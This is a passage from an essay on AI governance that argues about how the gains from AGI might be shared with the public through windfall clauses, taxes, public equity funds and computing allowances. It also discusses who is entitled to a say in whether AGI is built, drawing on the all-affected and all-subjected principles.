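A party that is likely to win is harder to persuade. A party with a probability p of winning does better to race if p × 13.8 is greater than 6.91, which requires a chance of just over 50%. If the parties were all 8.2 billion people on earth, and the prize grew so that an equal split still gave each person 1,000 times their present wealth, a person would race with more than about a 23% chance of winning, because the winner would take so much more.

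These results depend on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If it never did, a party with one chance in 1,000 would be indifferent between racing and splitting, and a party with any better chance would race. The logarithm seems a fair approximation of wealth's value to someone who wants a comfortable life. Bostrom and colleagues think something similar is true of power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. But a government that wants to outspend a military rival, or a founder who wants to settle other planets, can use every extra dollar. *Superintelligence 28* also notes that wealth may keep more of its value in future if it can buy people extra time, not just entertainments they have no time to enjoy.

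The prudential argument is also strongest while nobody knows who will win the race to build advanced AI. In 2018, Bostrom and colleagues wrote that nobody was sure who would build it, or where. A handful of companies have since pulled well ahead, so they have less reason than before to insure themselves against losing.

The girl in Azerbaijan never had a chance of winning, so she has nothing to offer the leaders in return for a share. Out of self-interest, the leading companies could make a deal with one another, and perhaps the United States could make one with China, without considering her, so her claim depends on fairness. But a claim based on risk would disappear if superintelligence were perfectly safe, while the argument from self-interest would still hold.

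### Contribution, common heritage and need

People also defend a public share of AGI's gains on grounds that have nothing to do with danger. One is contribution. Models learn from writing, pictures and computer code that a very large number of people produced, and their developers build on decades of research that taxpayers funded. Another is common heritage, the idea that some things belong to humanity as a whole, which international law applies to minerals on the deep seabed. A third is need. These grounds favour different people:

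| | Risk without consent | Contribution | Common heritage | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence farmer who has never been online | Yes | Very little | Yes | Yes |
| Rich novelist whose books trained the models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Founder of a frontier developer | No, because the founder chose the risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poor child born after the danger has passed | No | No | Yes | Yes |

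Payment by contribution would send most of the money to prolific writers and programmers, and to the taxpayers of countries with large science budgets, many of whom are already well off. Another objection is that an engineer who learned the trade from library books does not owe their authors part of her salary. One reply is that the engineer does not put those authors out of work, while a model trained on people's work may replace them. That is a good reason to help people who lose their livelihoods, but not to pay contributors who lose nothing.

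A claim based on common heritage includes everybody. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has suggested a fund that would belong to all of humanity and entitle everyone born on earth to a share. Children born after a safe transition would qualify, although they never faced the danger. The comparison with the seabed is weak in one respect, because training a model on Euclid's geometry doesn't use it up the way mining uses up nickel.

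Greene's reading of the Asilomar principle suggests a better basis for treating AGI as common property. Greene feared that the greatest power humans ever develop would belong to whoever got it first. Only one party can be first, and if being first brings lasting power, the winner does take something from everyone else. But everyone else would lose power at least as much as money, and a yearly payment would not restore that power.

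The argument from need, like the prudential argument, starts from the fact that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) adds that AI might leave many people unable to find work through no fault of their own, and that poor countries might lose the chance to grow by selling cheap labour, as others did. These are reasons to help the poor, but a fortune made from oil could help them just as much. Need alone does not explain why AGI developers in particular should pay, unless they caused the need or are the only ones rich enough to meet it.

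The people in greatest need may also be the hardest to reach. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue that as AI systems take over decisions about credit, insurance and public programmes, they will favour people whose identities and transactions they can verify. These systems could overlook street traders and small farmers in the Global South, who leave few records, even though their work is still useful. Rich people in the same countries would stay connected, so the exclusion would follow class as well as nationality. This is a forecast with little measurement to support it. But the concern applies to benefit sharing, because a payment that requires a bank account and a verified identity would miss some of the people with the best claim to it.

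### Customers may already get most of the gain

People who buy a new product share in its benefits without any special arrangement, as long as it is worth more to them than it costs. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation in American business outside farming since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Innovators captured about 7% at first, but lost that share as their advantage wore off. Nearly all the rest went to other people, largely through lower prices.

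If AGI follows the same pattern, an invention worth $1 trillion to society would bring its developer about $22 billion. A critic of benefit sharing can say that the other $978 billion is the public's share, and that governments need do nothing more. Bostrom (2025) similarly argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that competition between several AGI companies would drive down their profits, and that governments in many countries would tax what remained.

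This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the public gets only what a company gives away. A fair share need not be paid in money, and a patient whom AGI cures of cancer has received a very large share. But Nordhaus's figure is an average for past inventions in one rich country, and it does not show how the 98% was divided. A farmer who still cannot afford a new medicine after its price falls does not benefit from the lower price.

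AGI might also break the pattern. O'Keefe and colleagues give reasons why a few firms could dominate the industry worldwide, which would let them keep prices high. If AI also replaced most human labour, many people would lose the wages they now use to buy things. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that economists disagree about both predictions. The sensible conclusion is that cheap products reduce what developers owe their customers, perhaps to nothing in some cases, but do little for people who buy almost nothing.

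### Whether sharing weakens incentives

Bostrom and colleagues warn in a footnote that if developers must pay for all the harm they might do but collect only some of the good, their incentives may be worse than if they paid for none of the harm. Nordhaus's estimate also strengthens this objection. Suppose an invention costs 1 to develop, brings society benefits worth 100 and imposes an expected harm of 10 on bystanders. Society gains 89 overall. An innovator who keeps 2.2% of the benefit makes a profit of 1.2, but would lose 8.8 if they also had to pay bystanders the full 10, so nobody would undertake the project.

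One solution is to take a share of the profits instead of charging for the risk. In the same example, an innovator who gives up half the profit still has 0.6, so the invention goes ahead. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise want any commitment to share AI profits to leave a company better off whenever it earns more. Sharing profits doesn't remove the problem completely, because investors in risky ventures rely on a few huge successes to pay for many failures. If the public takes half of each success, some ventures will no longer be worth trying.

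Whether less investment would be a loss depends on the venture. Fewer attempts to cure malaria would be bad, but somewhat less investment in a technology with a 5% chance of killing everyone might not be. Sharing the benefits could also make the race to build AGI less dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses competition between firms that have each promised to donate a large part of any extreme profits, and argues that the promise reduces how much a firm loses if a competitor wins. This gives each firm less reason to skimp on safety.

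### What a payment can make up for

Bostrom and colleagues propose a Risk Compensation Principle for cases where the people who create a risk could not compensate the victims afterwards, because the victims would be dead or the money would run out. They say policymakers should then consider making those who create the risk pay everyone exposed to it for the risk itself. This includes the risk of extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate. Employers do something similar when they give workers extra pay for dangerous jobs, including the many workers who never have an accident.

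Bostrom's life-expectancy model gives a rough idea of how large such compensation would have to be. Someone with 40 years left to live, who faces a probability x of dying in a catastrophe when AGI is launched, breaks even if success brings at least 40x/(1 − x) extra years of life. That comes to about two years for a 5% risk, ten years for a 20% risk and 40 years for a 50% risk. If AGI transformed medicine and everyone could use it, developers could easily provide the two years needed to offset a 5% risk.

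Timing also matters, because a share paid only after success is worthless to someone who lives through years of risky development and dies of old age before the gains appear. Developers could pay people in advance, but they would have to do so before earning the fortune that would make the payments affordable.

A harder objection is that paying people does not make it right to endanger them without their consent. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and then leaves $10,000 on the bedside table has still done wrong. Some people would also refuse to take the risk for any amount of money. In an online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one reader told Bostrom that most of humanity did not want superintelligence and did not consent to the risks.

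The best reply is that, under the fairness argument, sharing the benefits is necessary for a project to be acceptable but may not be sufficient, so the argument does not imply that payment can replace permission. A driver who injures a pedestrian must pay the hospital bill even if he should never have been on the road, and paying it does not entitle him to drive that way again. Similarly, developers who should not have gone ahead would still owe people a share. But in practice a yearly payment could easily come to look like permission, and people who depended on it might be slower to object to the next training run.

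Sharing the benefits also leaves open how much the developers should keep. Another reader in the same discussion had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk of extinction. This reader found it hard to accept a plan that would legitimise huge fortunes for founders and early investors who, in the reader's view, had made catastrophe more likely. Someone replied that these people had invested their time and money under the existing rules, so there should be a presumption against confiscating the proceeds afterwards, though governments could still tax them more heavily. That is a reasonable defence of letting them keep something, but not of letting them keep nearly everything, because the existing rules did not require the consent of the people put in danger.

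### A worldwide risk and a national payout

If bearing the risks of AGI entitles people to a share of its benefits, then paying only one country's citizens leaves out most of the people who are entitled. A project that benefited only Americans would exclude about 95.8% of the world's population. Politicians, however, find it easiest to promise benefits to their own voters.

Bostrom argues that a nationalised American project might be less fair than private companies whose shares anyone in the world can buy. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He puts worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while an American national project would be at about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake.

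The comparison counters the assumption that public ownership is always more equal, but both figures are close to the maximum. Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence as shareholders, and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for those who cannot afford them. But these buyers would then be paying for what, under the fairness argument, the developer already owes.

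A government can defend a national payout. It can tax only the companies within its reach, and most people think it has special duties to its own citizens. It could justify paying them by their need or by the research their taxes funded. But it could not claim that the payment compensates everyone who bears the risk, because people in other countries bear it too. Similarly, a factory that endangers two villages could not compensate both by paying only the one where its owners live.

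## Ways to give the public a share

A legislature mostly taxes and spends within its own country, but a company can promise money to people anywhere. Under the windfall clause, a company would make that promise in writing before it became rich, since it might be less willing to share the money afterward. Other proposals rely on taxes, public ownership of shares, or free use of the technology.

### The windfall clause

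O'Keefe and colleagues designed a scheme in which a developer signs a contract with a distributor, such as a charitable trust, before the developer has any serious prospect of enormous profits. Each year the developer compares its pre-tax profits with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces that year. Once its profits are large enough by that comparison, it pays part of them to the distributor, which spends the money for the benefit of people everywhere. The distributor can sue if the developer doesn't pay, because it is a party to the contract.

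The rates rise in brackets, as in an income tax:

| Profits as a share of world output | Part of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm with profits equal to 2% of world output pays nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% on the next 0.9% and 20% on the remaining 1%. As a percentage of world output, it owes

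(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 1) = 0.209%,

which is about 10% of its profits. If the world produces $120 trillion a year, close to its recent level, the firm earns $2.4 trillion and pays about $251 billion, or $31 for each person on earth.

Smaller profits would bring the public almost nothing. A firm that earned $500 billion in the same year would owe $3.8 billion, or 46 cents per person. The public would also get much less if profits were split among several firms. Ten firms that each earned 0.9% of world output would together owe 0.08% of it, while a single firm with the same total profits would owe 1.6%. The clause therefore insures against one company taking over a large part of the world economy, but does little if AGI makes several companies very rich.

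Signing early costs a company little. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but they put the expected cost at the time of signing at $649 million. They argue that this low cost also makes the promise lawful in Delaware, where courts let directors give away company money within reasonable limits. The argument weakens as AGI gets closer. With the other assumptions unchanged, a developer with a 20% chance of such profits would face an expected cost of about $13 billion, and more if the profits came before 2060.

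O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how the distributor should divide the money, for example whether every country should get the same amount per person or poor countries should get more. Since the clause is meant to benefit everyone, they suggest letting the public elect some of the people who spend the money, or letting individuals challenge spending decisions in court.

It may be difficult to make a very rich company pay. The company could book its profits in a subsidiary that never signed the clause, so O'Keefe and colleagues want the clause to cover affiliates and to measure profits from the whole group's combined accounts. They concede that the clause probably cannot deal with a company that deliberately breaks it. The legal groundwork is also incomplete, because a series on seven common-law jurisdictions, which includes *England & Wales & Windfalls*, stopped in 2023.

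A company can also lawfully abandon a voluntary limit. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at one hundred times their investment, then dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. An outside distributor with a right to sue would make such a change harder, because the company could not cancel the promise on its own.

### Taxes and dividends

A legislature can tax companies or investors without relying on their promises, and a tax authority can seize the property of anyone who refuses to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. They defend the clause because a single company can sign it without waiting for a political majority, and because it can send money across borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that taxes might not be enough if a few developers monopolised the profits.

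Some people have proposed taxes that they would pay themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could finance a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Amodei also suggested universal capital accounts, which would give people investments of their own. The proposals did not include rates or amounts.

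A tax on profits and a tax on capital gains would raise money at different times. A profits tax collects nothing from a developer that spends all its revenue on computers. Investors pay capital gains tax when they sell shares for more than they paid, so this tax could raise money from a stock-market boom before the developers made any profit. But a founder who never sold shares would pay no capital gains tax.

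A framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay ties help to the level of unemployment. At around 5%, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the government should open existing tax-favoured investment accounts to more people and let those accounts hold more than index funds, the only investments they can hold now. At 10%, the priority would be larger unemployment insurance. Only unprecedented unemployment would call for new taxes and perhaps a basic income or a public fund with stakes in companies.

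These triggers make more sense if the public's share is justified by need than if it is justified by risk. A nurse who keeps her job is in as much danger from a catastrophe as a programmer who loses his, but would receive much less. The framework is also written for the United States, although Anthropic intends its principles to apply elsewhere.

Amodei has also appealed to self-interest. In a January essay, he urged billionaires to support a good tax on AI wealth because otherwise they would "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob", as Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reported. This gives rich people a reason to accept some tax, but not necessarily one that pays people abroad, since foreigners cannot vote to impose a worse one.

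### Public ownership of shares

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and investors put a price on it today, so a public fund that owns shares in a developer has something valuable before the developer earns its first profit. The fund can get income by collecting any dividends or selling some of the shares. Americans usually cite the Alaska Permanent Fund, which grew out of the state's oil revenue, as the model. It holds over $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026.

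OpenAI prefers a voluntary gift. It published a plan for a "public wealth fund" in April 2026, and in early July the Financial Times reported that it might give the US government 5% of the company. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*, Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage, and Congress would probably have to approve the arrangement.

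Sanders's bill would make the contribution compulsory and ten times larger. Any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would owe a one-time tax of 50% of its stock, due within 90 days. The tax would cover data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services, and a company with other businesses would have to split them off. Each year the fund would pay 5% of its value to the Treasury for direct payments to Americans and needs such as health care and housing. To catch evasion, the bill would require anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI products or services to report the purchase to the tax authorities. The bill would also apply to companies that moved abroad but kept their American management or most of their shareholders.

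President Trump has expressed interest but has not settled on a plan. In June he promised that if AI companies gave something back, "the public will become very rich". Vice President JD Vance said he preferred equity to cash payouts, according to Tom's Hardware. The administration had already taken 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting an earlier government grant into shares. AI developers have no comparable grants to convert, and Semafor reported doubts that the government could afford meaningful stakes at their much higher valuations. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for Trump's idea.

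The sums involved differ enormously. These figures assume 340 million Americans, a world population of 8.2 billion and a fund that pays out 5% of its value a year:

| Public stake | Value | Value per US resident | Value per person worldwide | Yearly payment per US resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5.20 | $6 |
| 5% of a company worth $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $206 | $8.50 | $10 |
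| 50% of the companies in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $850 | $1,030 |

A 5% stake in a $1.4 trillion company is worth $206 per American, which people could easily mistake for a yearly income. If the fund sold the whole stake to pay them that amount, it would have nothing left for the following year. Much of the gap between the proposals exists because they cover different numbers of companies. Sanders's estimate implies that the taxed companies are worth $14 trillion together, so even a 5% stake in all of them would pay each American about $100 a year.

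In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office stated that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses if they fell in value. This is only partly right. The government would not have paid for its shares, but it would own half of each company, so the fund would bear half of any loss and its yearly payments would shrink. The payments might also use up the fund's shares. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its holding every year, which would reduce its stake from 50% to about 30% after ten years.

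The bill would also take half the stock of a start-up with $200 million in AI sales but none from one with $199 million. O'Keefe and colleagues warned against such sudden jumps because a company near the threshold gains by staying small or hiding its sales. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square expected the tax to drive AI companies abroad. The rules on moving abroad partly address this objection, but they would not stop a founder from starting the next company in another country. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

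None of the proposals has become policy. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks about OpenAI's 5% as "very preliminary", and Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would contribute. An American AI fund was still only an idea when Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) examined it in late August. Roll Call (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Trump could also veto it.

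The bill's central idea is popular. In a Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults, reported by CNBC in July 2026, 69% favoured forcing AI companies to give half their shares to a publicly owned fund, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*. With a sample of that size, chance would usually shift the result by only two or three percentage points. The wording of the question could affect it more, as Stanciuc acknowledges. Some supporters might change their minds if they heard that pension funds would also lose half their AI shares. The result also concerns a fund for Americans, so it is not evidence that they would share the money with the rest of the world.

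### When a regulator owns shares

A public stake in an AI developer would give officials a financial reason to approve a model they have doubts about, because delaying its release may lower the developer's share price. If a delay took 10% off the value of a $1.4 trillion company, a public fund with a 5% stake would lose $7 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose $70 billion. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Financial Express that a government with such a stake becomes "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public interest. Zuckerman suspects that companies find a public fund attractive partly because it may protect them from regulation and competition.

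Defenders of public ownership can point out that governments already profit from the companies they regulate. The US federal government takes 21% of a company's taxable profits, a larger interest in those profits than a 5% stake would give it. Governments also earn a great deal from cigarette taxes and still restrict cigarette sales. This is a good reply to the claim that any financial interest corrupts a regulator. But a government can tax whichever companies succeed, while owning shares in particular companies gives it a reason to protect them from newcomers. It can also see a fall in the share price the same day, whereas lost tax revenue is spread over years and hard to trace to one decision.

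Non-voting shares, one proposed remedy, would stop politicians from using the stake to run the company, for instance to make its models flatter the president. The conflict of interest would remain, because non-voting shares lose just as much value when a regulator delays a release. The public would also give up the influence that some supporters of public ownership want most. For Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, the central question is whether the public will have a meaningful say in how a few AI companies change work and public debate.

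Another remedy is to put the shares in an independent fund, so that the regulator neither manages them nor receives the income. Sanders's bill would create a seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. One member would represent expertise in AI safety and another would represent labour. The commission could use its votes to block companies' decisions.

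That would separate the fund from the regulator on paper, but politicians would still appoint the commissioners and answer to the voters who received the payments. The commission would also have its own conflict, because the bill requires it to promote both public safety and financial solvency. The bill's summary does not establish which goal comes first if, for example, blocking a dangerous training run would cut the fund's value by a fifth.

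A fund could reduce the conflict much further by gradually selling its AI shares and buying others. Norway's fund invests oil revenue in thousands of companies around the world and holds over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per Norwegian. A delay to one AI model would barely affect a fund like that. But the public would lose its votes in AI companies and miss much of the gain if those companies outgrew everything else.

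A windfall clause largely avoids the problem. The money goes to a distributor that regulates nobody, and most of it would benefit people in other countries, so American officials would have little to gain from protecting the company's profits.

### Access to models and computing power

Developers could also share the technology itself. In 2024 Altman suggested that everyone might receive a share of the computing power that runs a future model, to use, resell or give away. A developer would give each person an allowance, such as a set number of hours of an AI agent's work each month, and bear the cost of running it. A government could buy the same allowance for its citizens. Either way, people would benefit as soon as the model was available, even if the developer never made a profit.

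A computing allowance suits people who can use it. A student could use it for private tutoring, and a small business could use it for accounting. A subsistence farmer who has never been online would need a phone, a connection and probably someone to help, or would have to sell the allowance for whatever price they could get. That price would also fall as computing became cheaper. And unless a contract or a law guaranteed the allowance, the developer could reduce it at any time, as companies often do with free services.

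Sharing access to AI models can conflict with safety. Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, had shown that frontier models could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure. A developer that gave everyone an equal allowance of such a model would also give one to criminals. If it instead offered the public a weaker model and kept the strongest for itself and a few trusted customers, the public would not have an equal share of the benefits. Cash payments avoid this problem because a company can send money to people it would not trust with its best model.

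### Seabed minerals and influenza vaccines

Governments have twice agreed in advance to share the gains from something that only a few countries or companies could exploit. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declares the minerals of the international seabed to be the common heritage of mankind. A company that wants to mine them needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the convention's member states. The Authority is supposed to collect payments and divide them fairly, with particular attention to developing countries.

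A separate article covers the outer continental shelf, the seabed more than 200 nautical miles from shore that still belongs to a coastal state. The state pays nothing for a site's first five years of production. In the sixth year it owes 1% of the value of what the site produces, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year, where it stays. A site producing $1 billion of oil a year would owe $10 million in its sixth year and $70 million a year from its twelfth. The Authority passes the money to member states, which decide whether any of it reaches individuals.

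The convention shows that countries can agree on exact rates long before anyone knows how large the gains will be. But the countries with the money and technology to mine had the most bargaining power. The United States and other industrial countries objected to the original terms, and a 1994 agreement removed, among other things, mining companies' duty to transfer technology to developing countries. The United States still has not joined. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law, without going through the Authority. By the end of that year no company had mined there commercially, so there were still no mining royalties to share after more than four decades of rules.

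The influenza arrangement began in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu virus with the World Health Organization (WHO) because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries send samples to a network of laboratories, and a vaccine maker that wants them signs a contract with the WHO. The maker chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of the vaccine it produces in a pandemic or reserving at least 10% for the WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also pay a combined total of about $28 million a year to help countries prepare.

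Unlike the seabed rules, the framework has collected money every year, because companies need something that the other side can withhold. Its main promise is untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. In a pandemic, a government might ban vaccine exports until its own citizens had enough, whatever the manufacturer had promised the WHO. The United States could similarly stop a developer from sending windfall payments abroad.

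Whether AGI's benefits are shared worldwide therefore depends partly on what the rest of the world could withhold. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that developers need, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them. Large markets such as India and the European Union could require a windfall clause from any developer that wants to sell there. Azerbaijan has little to bargain with on its own, but it could join other countries in setting the same condition. These countries would have the most influence while developers still needed foreign customers, and perhaps much less once AI systems could design and build their own chips.

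## Who is entitled to a say, and whether governments can speak for them

A country that wins a share of AGI's profits may still have no influence over whether anyone builds AGI. People who demand a say in that decision can mean very different things by "a say".

### Information, consultation, votes and vetoes

A developer informs the public when it announces a training run in advance. It consults the public when it asks for objections and considers those objections before going ahead. People vote when their combined choices decide whether the run goes ahead, and they hold a veto when it cannot start without their agreement. Giving every person a veto would amount to a ban, so a legislature or an agency would have to exercise any workable public veto on everyone's behalf.

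Informing or consulting people leaves the decision with the developer. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) describes a weaker kind of influence that also does so, in which the law requires decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people. Anthropic's directors already have a similar duty towards the people the company affects.

In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for how a chatbot should behave, but did not ask them whether to train its successor. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, credit public input with some real improvements to AI, but point out that a company that invites it still controls the agenda.

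Some people might give up any say in exchange for money. One vote among billions almost never changes a result, so a person who cares only about results has reason to prefer even a small yearly payment. But the payment is only as secure as the recipients' power to enforce it. When OpenAI dropped the cap on its investors' returns, the public had no vote on the change. A payment also gives recipients no influence over the most important choices, such as the launch date. Two people who receive the same payment may want very different dates, because one is dying and the other is 20.

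### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects is entitled to a say in it. The idea dates back at least to a maxim of Roman private law, that what touches all must be approved by all. Fung and Gray illustrate it with a novel by Neal Stephenson, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms. People abroad have no democratic way to influence the billionaire, and one country eventually sends soldiers. An AGI developer's project may similarly be lawful at home and still change life everywhere else.

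In 1970, the political scientist Robert Dahl stated the modern version of the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a say in them. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could extend voting rights across borders. A Latin American friend had suggested, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

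In 2007, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle of giving affected people a say must include everyone whom any possible option might affect, even options that nobody has yet put on the agenda. *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2016) sets out the argument. If only the people whom a decision actually affects may vote, nobody can tell who they are until the vote is over. For example, if a company decides against a training run, the run affects no outsiders, so none of them was entitled to vote, but if it decides to go ahead, they all were. Goodin accepted that his view was a reason to give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". The only limit he found convincing was to count people whom a decision would probably affect, not everyone whom it possibly might.

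That limit excludes hardly anyone from decisions about AGI. Even someone who thinks the risk of extinction is one in a million may expect AGI to change most people's work and their countries' security.

Since nobody can run the world by universal vote, Goodin offered two fallbacks. Goodin preferred a limited world body that would hear appeals from people harmed by states in which they have no vote. Failing that, international law would require those states to compensate them.

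Koenig-Archibugi thinks the principle is less demanding than it looks, because early decisions narrow later ones. If the whole public had already decided whether AGI may exist and within what limits, a hospital that wanted an AI system for its wards would need to involve only its patients and staff. At present, a few companies make the early decision, and everyone else gets a say in how schools and hospitals adapt to it.

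A more basic objection is that affecting people does not always wrong them. According to its abstract, *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that supporters of the principle have not specified what the wrong is. A baker who opens a better shop may ruin the baker across the street, but few people would give the old baker a vote on the opening. In Nozick's example, several men want to marry the same woman. None of them is entitled to a say in her choice, even though it matters enormously to them all.

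Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, answers by limiting the principle to people's essential interests in governing and developing their own lives. The more a decision threatens those interests, the stronger the claim to a say. The suitors fail this test because giving them a vote would take away the woman's control of her own life. The old baker's case is harder, since losing a livelihood is serious, but the baker can find other work. A developer cannot easily use either example in its own defence, because training a frontier model is not a private choice like marriage and could kill other people.

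### Coercion as the test

The philosopher Nancy Fraser rejects the all-affected principle because she argues that everything affects everyone. The rival all-subjected principle requires that people have a say in a system of rules only if they live under it or it can coerce them.

The principle that people are entitled to a say only in decisions that bind them by law or coerce them gives odd results for AGI. A developer that trains a model passes no laws and coerces nobody, so outsiders have no democratic claim against it, even if the model may kill them. If the US government banned the training run, the developer would be entitled to a say because the ban applied to it, but the people in other countries whom the ban protected would not. Defenders can reply that the principle applies only to states, and that people can ask their own state to restrain the company. Americans can do this with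 OpenAI, but a farmer in Malawi cannot, because Malawi's government has no authority over the company.

The two principles may include many of the same people, as Goodin argues in a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024). Many states claim the right to prosecute anyone, anywhere, who plans a terrorist attack or counterfeits their currency. Foreigners are therefore already subject to some of these states' laws and, under the all-subjected principle, should have a vote on at least those laws. The same reasoning would give foreigners a vote on an American law that restricted AGI projects abroad.

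Koenig-Archibugi adds that who is entitled to a say must depend on whom a body could coerce, rather than whom it does coerce, because the latter depends on who makes its decisions. A company that built a superintelligence that obeyed it might be able to coerce everyone. People who take that prospect seriously should want a say before the company has that power, whichever principle they prefer.

### Foreigners, future people and patients

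Under the all-affected principle, foreigners have as strong a claim to a say as Americans, because the danger from AGI does not shrink with distance. Giving them a vote is hard because no existing institution lets everyone on earth vote.

Future people cannot vote. A trustee could vote for them, but Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 future people is more than a million times the present population, so a trustee with one vote for each of them would outvote the living in every disagreement. If AGI caused extinction, those people would never exist, and philosophers dispute whether a decision can wrong people whom it prevents from being born. An advisory office avoids both problems. Wales, for example, has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions but cannot veto them.

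Patients whom AGI might cure are also affected, and they could die if it were banned. Whether they should have more influence than healthy people depends on the version of the all-affected principle. One version, as *Future People, the All Affected Principle* explains, gives everyone affected an equal chance to take part, while another gives people influence in proportion to what they have at stake.

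Giving people influence in proportion to their stake sounds fairer than giving them equal votes, but it would be very hard to do. A dying woman could ask for extra votes because she may not survive a delay, and a healthy man of 20 could ask for them because a catastrophe would take 60 years of his life. To weigh their claims, an official would have to decide how likely AGI is to save her and how likely it is to kill him, which is what the vote was supposed to settle. Equal voting avoids this problem, but it lets a healthy majority outvote the sick, which is a serious drawback of leaving the decision to the public.

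### Permission before anyone builds AGI

Most proposals to regulate AI are meant to make AGI safer, on the assumption that companies will build it. Lazar and Pascal argue that before companies build AGI, the public should decide whether it wants it. AGI would transform everyone's economy and politics, they say, and in a democracy the people are supposed to govern together, as equals. They also argue that countries can choose not to build AGI, since they have held back human cloning.

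They would want this permission even for an AGI that was perfectly safe and obedient. If AGI governed better than people do, voters might hand over one public task after another and eventually let it choose their priorities. Democracy would then have ended without anyone seizing power. A safety test could not detect this danger, because the danger comes from people's readiness to defer to a system that works well.

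Lazar and Pascal call the companies' unilateral pursuit of AGI "self-evidently undemocratic", but this is not self-evident. Nobody voted on the printing press or the internet, and in a free country people may generally do what the law does not forbid. A developer can fairly argue that elected officials in the United States have had their chance to object. Legislators could have banned AGI and have not, and President Trump has openly opposed a slowdown because it might help China, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

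A legislature's silence is weak evidence of permission when most voters never considered the question, and it is no evidence of permission from people in other countries.

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute launched the statement on October 22, 2025, with signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

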